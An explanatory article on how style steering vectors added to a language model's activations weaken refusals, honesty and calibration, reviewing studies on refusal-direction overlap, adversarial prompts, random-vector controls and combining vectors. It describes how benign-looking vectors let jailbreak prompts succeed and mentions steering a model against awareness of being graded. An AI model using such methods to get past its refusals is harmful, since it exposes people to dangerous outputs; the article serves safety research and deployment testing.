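# How style steering vectors interfere with a language model's safety behaviors

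## Steering vectors and the safety behaviors they can disturb

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to the internal state of a large language model while it generates text. This changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A style vector is a steering vector meant to change only stylistic features of the text, such as tone, length, format or persona. A company that wants short, warm answers from its chatbot could add one vector for brevity and another for warmth.

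The same chatbot also protects people by refusing dangerous requests, mostly avoiding false statements, and expressing doubt when its answer may be wrong. A style vector should not change these behaviors, but it may, because it acts on the same internal state they depend on. Researchers have already found single vectors that seem harmless but change how often a model refuses requests.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

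A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and its contents at one layer and one token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

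Steering slips one more addition into this process:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive.

The model's own neurons work in much the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron inside a layer as a "context-gated steering vector", which adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to the current text. An ordinary steering vector has no such gate, so it is added whether the user asks for a soup recipe or a way to hurt someone.

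The strength α, one of three settings a developer must choose, controls how strongly the vector affects the model. A negative α reverses the effect, so a brevity vector should then make answers longer. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers rescale the vector to length one and others do not. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) leave their vectors at their natural length and try strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.

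The layer matters because a vector that works well at one layer may do little at another. Li and colleagues tested steering at every layer on harmless prompts and kept the range where it had a strong effect. Finally, a developer chooses whether to add the vector while the model processes the prompt, while it writes the answer, or both. Li and colleagues' standard protocol adds it at every token position after the prompt, so it steers the whole answer.

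The steering strength can vary from token to token. Xiong, He and colleagues (*Steering Externalities*, 2026) study a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a structured data format. At each token, they measure how far the activation already points along the JSON direction, then add just enough of the vector to bring that value to the average for prompts that ask for JSON.

### Building a style vector from two sets of prompts

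The usual recipe is difference of means. For a brevity vector it runs as follows:

1. Collect a hundred or so ordinary prompts, such as "Explain how vaccines work."
2. Make a second copy of each prompt and append "Be concise."
3. Run both sets through the model and record the activation at the chosen layer, for example at the last token of each prompt.
4. Average the activations for the prompts with the instruction, average those for the prompts without it, and subtract the second average from the first.

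The steering vector is v = mean(h with "be concise") − mean(h without it). Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, describes nearly the same method in a May 2026 post, using "respond tersely" instead of "be concise."

As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token instead of thousands. If the average activation is (3, 1) for the concise prompts and (1, 1.5) for the plain ones, the brevity vector is the difference, (2, −0.5). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (0.4, 2) to (1.4, 1.75).

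The subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common on average and leaves the differences. The concise prompts ask for brevity, but they also end in a command and are slightly longer than the plain ones, so traces of all three differences can end up in the vector. One check, which *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses, is to project the individual activations onto the line through the two means and see how cleanly the two groups separate. A clean separation shows that the vector separates the two sets, but the command and the extra length could be contributing to it along with brevity.

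The same method works for other styles with a different pair of sets. For tone, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) took the average activation for sentences in one style category and subtracted the average for all the other categories. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), which adds ratings by human readers, computes this kind of difference separately for each layer. For format, Xiong and colleagues compared prompts with and without a request for JSON, using 400 examples. On 100 new prompts, their vector raised the share of valid JSON in the output of Google's Gemma-7B-it from 69% to 81%.

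Persona vectors are often built from a single trait. Li and colleagues take multiple-choice questions in which one answer expresses a trait, such as openness, and the other expresses its opposite. They record the activation at the answer letter and average the differences. A persona can also be a particular person's way of writing. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts a user's real texts with style-neutral versions and treats difference of means as the simplest of several ways to extract a direction.

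The recipe isolates some styles more cleanly than others. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) splits an author's style into seven aspects, including tone, diction, syntax and structure, builds a vector for each, and then merges them. The vectors for tone and vocabulary were reliable, but those for structure and perspective were noisier because their contrasts also picked up other aspects of style. Since style vectors can pick up aspects of style they weren't meant to capture, they probably sometimes pick up something related to safety too.

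### Refusal, honesty and calibration

"Safety" covers several behaviors here, and a vector could damage one without touching the others.

Refusal means declining to do what a user asks. A model should refuse to help someone commit a crime, but it should not refuse to help with a tax form.

An honest model does not assert claims that contradict its own knowledge. A model that gives the correct date of a treaty and then agrees with a user who insists on a wrong one has failed at honesty, even though the user asked for nothing dangerous.

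Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as a single number, the expected calibration error. An honest model can still be badly calibrated if it overrates what it knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an example of poor calibration, in which people testing an early version of Mythos 5 on chemistry found that it stated derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. Anthropic uses separate evaluations for harmful requests, harmless requests, honesty and overconfidence.

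A style vector might disturb one safety behavior and leave another intact. For example, a brevity vector might remove hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not certain," because they add length, without changing any refusals. A test that counted only refusals would not detect the lost hedges.

### Counting refusals and failures to refuse

Two rates describe how well a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful compliance rate of 0% but a false refusal rate of 100%. False refusals are also a problem in practice. Without steering, Gemma-7B-it refused 18% of the harmless prompts that Xiong and colleagues gave it.

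Studies differ in how they decide which answers count as harmful. Xiong and colleagues use 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and a classifier trained for the task. Li and colleagues use the JailbreakBench set and have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label each answer as safe, harmful or incomprehensible. The "incomprehensible" label is important for steering because a vector applied too strongly can turn a model's output into gibberish, which lowers the harmful compliance rate without making the model safer in any way a deployer would care about.

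The wording of the requests also makes a large difference. A plain harmful request asks openly for something harmful, while an adversarial prompt rewords such a request to get past a model's refusals. A model may refuse nearly all plain requests and still comply with many adversarial prompts, so a vector can look safe when tested on plain requests and dangerous when tested on adversarial ones. Xiong and colleagues report results for both. In their setup, as when a company steers its own chatbot, the developer chooses the vector for ordinary reasons. The people sending adversarial prompts can't see or change it and interact with the model only through text.

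### The refusal direction and cosine similarity

Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that is tied to refusal. Its definition is another difference of means:

r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

Li and colleagues follow a 2024 construction by Arditi and colleagues and record h at the final token of each request. They treat the resulting refusal direction, r, as a workable stand-in for the model's refusal behavior. They also acknowledge other work arguing that refusal involves several directions, so r may not capture all of it.

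With both vectors in hand, a developer can ask how far a style vector points along the refusal direction. Cosine similarity gives the answer:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. If the refusal direction were (−1, 2), its cosine with the invented brevity vector (2, −0.5) would be about −0.65. Adding the brevity vector would then also push the model's state toward the side where harmless requests lie, even though nobody built it to affect refusals.

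In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so even a value like −0.2 indicates a real overlap. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares two ways of producing vectors that make a model imitate an author's style, using a model that represents each token with 2,560 numbers. Both ways captured style about equally well, but the average cosine between the two sets of vectors was between −0.03 and −0.05 at every layer measured, close to what unrelated vectors would give.

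Two vectors with the same effect on style may point in quite different directions, so researchers need to compare each one with r. Testing one brevity vector, for example, is not enough to certify another.

### Who steers deployed models in 2026

Few companies appear to use steering vectors in deployed models, as far as public documents show. The most prominent mention concerns limits on capability, not style. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it described in the system card hidden safeguards against using the model to develop rival frontier models. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, these would work "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported an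 outcry within hours, followed by an apology from the company. In the revised card, Anthropic mentions only "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities and explains that visible safeguards have replaced it. It remains unclear which of the three methods Anthropic used.

Anthropic uses steering in tests before release. According to the card, steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded also changed how it communicated in coding environments. In this case, steering content had a side effect on style, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

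At least two companies have offered style steering commercially. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a 2024 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a hypothetical business with ten customer segments, each with its own mix of conciseness and technical detail. Goodfire's product adjusted features extracted by a second trained model, rather than differences of means, but the idea of mixing styles was the same. The company had withdrawn the interface by February 2026. Rotascale, a little-known vendor, advertises steering vectors that customers can stack, and suggests that they "layer formality with conciseness." Its sales page doesn't show whether any customers do this.

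Tools for steering are getting better. Ko and Chen (2026), of IBM Research, note that vLLM, a major open-source library for running models, does not support activation steering by itself, and supply a plug-in that adds it. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, lets researchers attach steering vectors to individual requests. DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash locally, includes a verbosity vector as an example. Its developer, antirez, wrote in May 2026 about personally using vector steering.

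Goedecke has a plausible explanation for the slow uptake of steering vectors. Customers who use a model through an API have no access to its activations. The big labs do, but they can train the behavior they want instead. Anyone who wants something like brevity can ask for it in the prompt.

Evidence about side effects therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Li and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the ones most people use now, so the exact percentages measured on them may not carry over.

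A deployer who wants both brevity and warmth adds two vectors at once:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Steering vectors that each look harmless when tested alone may still do damage when summed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of vectors in which each vector steered a model well toward its own task, but their sum steered it toward a completely unrelated task. Hewitt constructed these pairs deliberately, so they show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it happens with ordinary style vectors.

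## How a single benign vector weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed two ways a harmless-looking vector can make a model refuse less often. The vector may point partly against the refusal direction, or it may change the first few words of the answer, which largely determine whether the rest will be a refusal. Both explanations could be true, since a push against the refusal direction could change the opening words.

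Most of the vectors in this research target character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Fewer and smaller tests have used vectors for format or length, which are closer to what a company would deploy.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The most detailed evidence on overlap comes from Li and colleagues, who built nine vectors for each of six models. The traits included sycophancy, openness, hallucination, a survival instinct, opposition to LGBTQ rights, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and "self-awareness", which here roughly means that the model presents itself as a competent text model. They chose traits with no explicit link to refusal so that any change in refusals would be a side effect.

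Each steered model received 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, and reworded in two simple, fixed ways. One rewording targets how the answer opens, and the other the words models use to refuse.

On plain requests, the harmful compliance rate usually changed by less than 15 points, where each point is one of 100 requests. The average change across all vectors and strengths was 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. Changes were much larger on adversarial prompts. Increases often exceeded 30 points and reached 57, and the largest decrease was 50. On Qwen2.5-14B, the average change was 3.3 points on plain requests but 20.6 and 15.6 points on the two adversarial versions.

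In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B plainly for help with counterfeiting money, and it refused in nearly the same words with and without a sycophancy vector. When they reworded the request, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered one complied.

(An illustration at the start of the paper gives a far bigger effect without adversarial prompts, a rise from 4% to 42% on the same model with the self-awareness vector alone. That is hard to square with an average change of 3.3 points, and the averages are the safer guide.)

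A trait's meaning poorly predicted its vector's effect. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally increased compliance with harmful requests, as one might expect, but the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and opposing LGBTQ rights reduced it. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how fast harmful compliance rises with steering strength:

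slope = (rate at strength 1.5 − rate at strength −1.5) / 3

A vector that gives 10% harmful compliance at −1.5 and 40% at 1.5 has a slope of 10 points per unit of strength. They then plotted the nine slopes for each model against the nine cosines and fitted a straight line. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. On the adversarial prompts that target the opening of the answer, R² was at least 0.85 for every model except the smallest. The results for the other two kinds of request are somewhat more mixed:

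| Model | R², plain requests | R², adversarial (opening) | R², adversarial (refusal vocabulary) | Average cut in effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

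The 0.02 for Qwen2.5-3B is weak evidence against the theory because steering changed that model's compliance on those prompts by only 1.4 points on average, which left little to predict. Everywhere else the relationship is strong and, as expected, vectors that point more against the refusal direction cause more harmful compliance.

The fits are good, but each line is based on nine points. All nine vectors also come from the same multiple-choice method, so a brevity or warmth vector built from ordinary prompts might not fall on the same line.

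The line is much steeper for some models than for others. On the opening-targeted prompts, a cosine lower by 0.1 is associated with about 4 extra points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength on Llama-2-7B and about 19 on Qwen2.5-32B. Li and colleagues infer that larger, more capable models are more sensitive to overlap. That would be worrying, because deployed models are far larger than any they tested.

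However, cosine similarity ignores vector length, and the vectors were not normalized. At the same cosine and nominal strength, a longer vector shifts the model's activations more. If the bigger models' vectors were longer relative to what those models can tolerate, the line would be steeper even if the models were no more sensitive. A comparison at matched vector lengths would settle whether they are.

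The same overlap affects harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector points against the refusal direction, and strengthening it lowered the false refusal rate. The anti-LGBTQ vector, which points along the refusal direction, raised that rate sharply. So a vector that appears to make a model safer may only be making it refuse more requests of every kind.

General damage to the models does not explain the changes in refusals well. Li and colleagues tested three of the vectors at the extreme strengths on two knowledge benchmarks, and accuracy changed by less than 5 points in most cases.

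### Why removing the overlap changes so little

If overlap causes the damage, then taking it out of the vector should repair the vector. Li and colleagues tried this by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction rescaled to length one, and v⊥ is what remains of the vector after the correction. For the invented brevity vector (2, −0.5) and the refusal direction (−1, 2), whose cosine was about −0.65, the formula gives v⊥ = (1.4, 0.7). The dot product of v⊥ with (−1, 2) is −1.4 + 1.4 = 0, so the corrected vector no longer overlaps with the refusal direction. It keeps most of its original first coordinate, which falls from 2 to 1.4.

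In the real models, the correction helped only a little. It cut the average change in harmful compliance by about 15 to 25% in every model above 3 billion parameters (last column of the table), so roughly four fifths of the effect remained after its supposed cause was removed. On Qwen2.5-14B with the opening-targeted prompts, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

The study's central puzzle is that overlap predicts the damage very well but seems to cause only a small part of it. Li and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true.

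One possibility is that refusal involves several directions, so a vector with no overlap with r̂ can still overlap with the others. This would also explain why the cosine with r̂ predicts the damage so well. Suppose a model had five equally important refusal directions, and every trait vector that pointed against one of them pointed against the other four to the same degree. The cosine with any one direction would then predict the total damage perfectly, but removing that direction from the trait vector would prevent only a fifth of the damage.

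The other explanation is that the correction guarantees zero overlap only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers transform the activation nonlinearly and may turn a push in some other direction back into a push against refusal.

The two explanations predict different things. If later layers regenerate the overlap, it should start at zero where the corrected vector enters and grow in the layers that follow. If refusal has several directions, the corrected vector should already overlap with some of the others at the layer where it enters.

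In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later used an optimization procedure, constrained ablation, to find a different direction to remove, and removing it worked far better. This result does not decide between the two explanations, because they optimized for the model's final output and the procedure could have found either a neglected refusal direction or one that later layers convert into a push against refusal.

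A clearly negative cosine is a reason for deployers to be suspicious of a style vector, but a cosine of zero, whether natural or the result of correction, does not show that the vector is safe.

### A shift in the first words of the answer

The second mechanism starts from how models write. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer splits into two factors:

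P(answer | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(the rest | request, first k tokens)

An answer that starts "I'm sorry, but" nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that starts "Sure, here is" nearly always goes on to help. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and does much less to stop it from continuing a harmful answer once it has started one. If so, a style vector could seriously weaken refusals by disturbing only the first few tokens.

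Xiong and colleagues tested this idea with two vectors. One of them, which they call a compliance vector, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate on plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. We can learn little about style from this result, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. They paired harmless instructions with refusing and complying replies, extracted the direction that separates the two, and pointed it away from refusal. A developer might well want such a vector to stop a model from refusing harmless questions, but it is unsurprising that it also weakens refusals of harmful ones.

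The JSON vector is the fairer test because asking for a data format has no obvious connection with harm. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised harmful compliance on plain requests from 0% to 11.5% (46 of 400). With adversarial prompts from one automated attack, the rate rose from 77% to about 89%. Two other attacks gave smaller increases, from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three extra harmful answers.

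The measured size of the JSON effect also depends on which judge counts the refusals. Xiong and colleagues ran a separate set of harmful requests, SorryBench, and used two automatic judges. By one judge's count, the JSON vector cut the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on Llama-2, 2 on Llama-3 and 15 on Gemma. By the other's, the cuts were 4, 3 and 5 points. Even without steering, Llama-3 refused 25% of the requests according to one judge and 86% according to the other. All six comparisons show a drop, so the JSON vector probably does weaken refusals, but these tests don't establish by how much.

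Part of this effect may come from the extra instruction in the JSON prompts. As with brevity vectors built by appending "Be concise", the vector may capture some general readiness to follow instructions as well as the format. A researcher could test this by building a vector from an unrelated appended instruction and checking whether it weakens refusals just as much.

#### Measuring where the answers diverge

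To see whether steering acts mainly on the opening of an answer, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models token by token. They had a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer the harmful requests, and kept the 125 answers that a classifier judged harmful. They then fed each request and its answer to both versions of the model, and measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at every position in the answer.

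The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its standard form it is

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the unsteered model's probability for token w, q(w) is the steered model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part ways.

Suppose only two first tokens were possible: "I", which usually begins a refusal, and an opening brace, which begins a JSON object. If the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the steered model gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.55. If the steered model instead gives them 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002.

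Xiong and colleagues found that the divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly settled at a lower level. Both vectors produced this early peak, which was especially pronounced on harmful requests. Consistent with this, sample outputs from the JSON-steered model often began with a brace where the unsteered model began with an apology.

This supports the idea that steering acts at the start of the answer, but doesn't prove it. The divergence shows that the probabilities changed, but not which tokens became more likely. A JSON vector should change the first token of almost any answer, because it steers the model toward JSON. The early peak is also partly built into the method, because by the tenth token of a fixed harmful answer, both versions of the model are given the same nine tokens of compliance and are likely to make similar predictions. Xiong and colleagues report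 these measurements for Llama-3 and Gemma, but their headline JSON result comes from Llama-2.

A more direct experiment would let the unsteered model write the first few tokens before turning the vector on. If refusals came back, that would mean the vector weakens them by changing how the response opens. Delaying the vector would then also be a simple fix for some styles, though probably not for JSON, where the opening brace is part of the format.

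The age of the models matters more here than it does for overlap. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-7B start answering immediately, while many current models reason first and may consider whether to refuse before the visible answer begins. The opening words of their answers may therefore have less effect on whether they refuse. But a vector applied at every token also steers the reasoning, so reasoning first doesn't guarantee safety.

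#### The t-SNE plot

Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. They plotted layer 30 activations for both kinds of request using t-SNE, which maps points with thousands of dimensions onto two, and drew a straight line between the two clusters. They then added the activations for harmful requests with steering applied. With the compliance vector, 60.8% of these fell on the harmless side of the line, compared with 58.2% for the JSON vector.

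This is weak evidence because the method distorts distances and directions, although it is designed to keep neighboring points together. A straight line on the map therefore does not correspond to a simple boundary in the model. Xiong and colleagues call the line illustrative.

Their own results also suggest that crossing it means little, because the measure does not track refusals. The compliance and JSON vectors' percentages are nearly equal, but according to the SorryBench judge, the compliance vector cut Llama-3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut it only to 83%.

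Xiong and colleagues also give an argument that is more convincing than the plot. They show that a simple linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations at any layer. The classifier computes a score w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights and h is the activation. Adding αv to the activation shifts this score by α(w · v) for every request, and a large enough shift moves a harmful request across the threshold. This is the same overlap mechanism, with w in place of the refusal direction, and a researcher can measure w · v directly in the full space without a plot.

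### A vector for short answers

An appendix to Li and Kasneci's August 2026 paper has the closest thing to a test of a real style vector. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward conciseness at a strength of 1 and measured harmful compliance on plain requests and on six kinds of adversarial prompt. The vector made answers shorter.

On plain requests, harmful compliance nearly doubled from 2.4% to 4.6%, an increase of about two requests in a hundred. Averaged over all seven kinds of request, it rose from 24.5% to 32.5%.

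The change in compliance varied widely across the six kinds of adversarial prompt. Compliance rose by 26.1 points on one kind, from 44.4% to 70.5%, and by 22.0, 14.4, 9.2 and 3.4 points on four others. On the sixth, it fell by 20.9 points. Those prompts contain a string of characters that a computer search has optimized, and their success may depend on fine details of the model's internal state that any steering disrupts. A developer who tested only that kind of prompt would have concluded that the brevity vector made the model much safer.

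The false refusal rate fell by half a percentage point on ordinary harmless prompts and did not change on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This makes the weakened refusals hard to spot in normal use. If the vector had simply made the model more agreeable, one might expect fewer false refusals too, but the model refused only about 1% of harmless prompts to begin with, so the rate could not have fallen much.

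Li and Kasneci tested two vectors for traits that safety researchers already worry about, on the same model and in the same way. A sycophancy vector raised average harmful compliance by 10.6 points, and a vector for preferring immediate rewards raised it by 4.2. The conciseness vector was about as risky. Its average increase fell between those two, and on plain requests it raised compliance the most, by 2.2 points compared with 0.8 and 0.5 for the others.

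These results come from one vector on one model at one strength, so the exact figures may not be typical of brevity vectors. They may also slightly understate harmful compliance, since shorter answers have less room for the detail that makes them harmful. The experiment does not show how the vector weakens refusals. Terse answers may leave out the apologies and explanations with which models usually refuse, which would change the opening words of the response, or this particular vector may point against the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction would be a useful first clue.

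### Random vectors as a control

The comparison so far, between a steered model and an unsteered one, doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the particular direction and how much comes from pushing the model's activations away from those it had during training. A natural control is to add a vector that doesn't represent any concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 families, among others, with thousands of random directions. They set the steering strength in proportion to the average length of the model's activations at the steered layer, so that a given setting was comparable across models. They used the same 100 harmful requests as Li and colleagues, in plain form, and counted incoherent answers as safe. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests.

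The ICLR 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. At moderate strengths, the average was 4.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. The models still worked at these strengths. Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test, for example, fell by less than one percentage point.

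On Llama-3.1-8B, random steering produced harmful answers to 13% of the requests about fraud and deception, but to only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. Steering in the middle layers weakened refusals most, while steering in the last third of the network had much less effect.

Korznikov and colleagues then replaced the random vectors with 1,000 meaningful ones from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to break activations into recognizable concepts. Goodfire had released the autoencoder for this kind of steering. Across the full set of requests, the steered model complied with harmful requests 4.6% of the time on average, the same as with random vectors. On a single request that the researchers studied more closely, the compliance rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the meaningful vectors than with random ones.

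The average was low, but 817 of the 1,000 vectors made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and the most damaging vector made it comply with 35. Some of the worst vectors had labels that suggest ordinary matters of style, such as "providing a list of options" and "brand identity." In another example, a vector for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had previously refused.

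A vector that stopped the model from refusing one harmful request usually did not stop it from refusing another. Testing a style vector on only a few harmful requests can therefore miss the requests it affects.

Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't fully explain these results. A random vector is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it can hardly weaken refusals by pointing against it. Korznikov and colleagues also checked harmful vectors from the autoencoder and found that their cosines with the refusal direction were near zero. They conclude that steering interferes with how the middle layers form a refusal, rather than subtracting one that is already there. This is also consistent with Li and colleagues' suggestion that later layers can regenerate a push against refusal.

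But random disruption can't explain everything Li and colleagues saw. Some of their vectors made models refuse more, and reversing a vector's sign reversed its effect, whereas disruption alone would weaken refusals in both directions. Most plausibly, a vector has a general disruptive effect that depends mainly on its size, and a further effect that depends on its direction and can add to the damage or offset it. A style vector that raises harmful compliance on plain requests by 4 points may have no more effect than a random vector of the same length. To find out, a developer has to test that random vector on the same model.

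The balance between the two effects seems to vary by model. In their main experiments, Li and Kasneci steered three models in both directions with vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. On the two Qwen models, positive steering raised harmful compliance on adversarial prompts and negative steering mostly lowered it, as expected from overlap.

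In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, average compliance rose on all seven kinds of request at a strength of 1.5, by 14 to 37 points, and on five of the seven at −1.5, by up to 24 points. If a company found a brevity vector risky on a model like this, it could not assume that reversing the vector to get longer answers would be safe.

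## Whether added vectors keep their intended effects

Combining style vectors often fails to produce all the intended styles at once. This also matters for safety, because the obvious fix for a vector that has stopped working is to increase its strength, which disturbs the model more.

### Adding at one layer or at several

The sum for two vectors at a single layer extends to any number k:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

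At separate layers, each vector vᵢ enters at its own layer lᵢ:

h′(lᵢ) = h(lᵢ) + αᵢvᵢ, for each i from 1 to k

The model keeps computing between injections, so the second vector meets an activation that the first has already changed.

When all the vectors enter at one layer, simple geometry gives the size of the total push. If each has length one and a strength of 1, then

|v₁ + … + vₖ|² = k + 2 × (the sum of the cosines of all pairs)

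For perpendicular vectors the cosines are zero and the total length is √k. If every pair has the same cosine c, the length is √(k + k(k − 1)c), so overlapping vectors add up faster:

| Number of vectors | Length of sum, perpendicular | Length of sum, all cosines 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 3.32 |

A model's output becomes incoherent when the vectors added to it are too strong. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a paper on a steering method of that name, added pairs of character-trait vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and had another model rate the coherence of the output from 0 to 100. The average rating was 90 at half the vectors' reference strength, 46 at full strength, and 6 at twice full strength. If the general disruption seen with random vectors also grows with the total size of the added vectors,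 combining four style vectors would cause considerably more of it than using any one of them.

Real vectors also differ in length. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, the longest of Ghasemi and colleagues' trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two such vectors are perpendicular, their sum points mostly in the direction of the longer one, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to it and only 0.34 to the shorter one. Rescaling every vector to length one prevents this, but the developer still has to choose how strongly to apply each vector.

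### How a tone vector and a length vector leak into each other

Suppose a warmth vector t and a brevity vector s both have length one and a cosine of 0.3. A developer adds αt + βs. The push along each direction is then

- along t: α + 0.3β
- along s: β + 0.3α

With both strengths at 1, the model gets a push of 1.3 in each direction, 30% more than the developer intended. If the developer sets β to −1 to get warm but longer answers, each push shrinks to 0.7 of its intended size.

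Unequal strengths make the leak worse. A company that wants very warm and slightly longer answers might choose α = 4 and β = −1. The net push along s is then −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, slightly toward *shorter* answers.

The developer can correct for this by setting the pushes in the two equations to the values they want, 4 and −1, and solving for the coefficients, which gives α ≈ 4.7 and β ≈ −2.4. But this increases the length of the total push from 3.8 to 4.6. The correction also assumes that the push along a direction determines the effect on the text, which may not be true after later layers process the activations.

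An overlap of 0.3 is realistic for style vectors. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert tones.

### Conflicting results from plain addition

Early evidence on merging vectors was discouraging. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built five vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth-seeking, and myopia, meaning a preference for smaller rewards now. They tried eight ways of merging the five into one vector, which they added at a single layer. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction, and the effect on opposition to immigration tended to reverse.

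Half of these merged vectors were averages, which cut each original vector to a fifth of its strength, so weak effects are unsurprising. The sums had the opposite problem, a larger total steering strength. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. The researchers tuned each vector's strength separately and did not retune for the combination, so better settings might have worked.

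Injecting the five vectors at five neighboring layers worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had to single vectors, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy barely changed, but its vector had not worked on its own either.

Because of this result, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used separate layers from the start. Their vectors were much closer to style. The brevity vector, for example, cut one movie plot written by Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini from 324 words to 81 at a strength of 20, and to 23 at a strength of 40. When they combined format with length, or lowercase text with avoiding a given word, Phi-3 followed both constraints more often with steering than without it.

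The combination worked, but that doesn't show that separate layers were the reason. Stolfo and colleagues combined two vectors instead of five, on a different model, and their constraints were concrete enough for a program to check.

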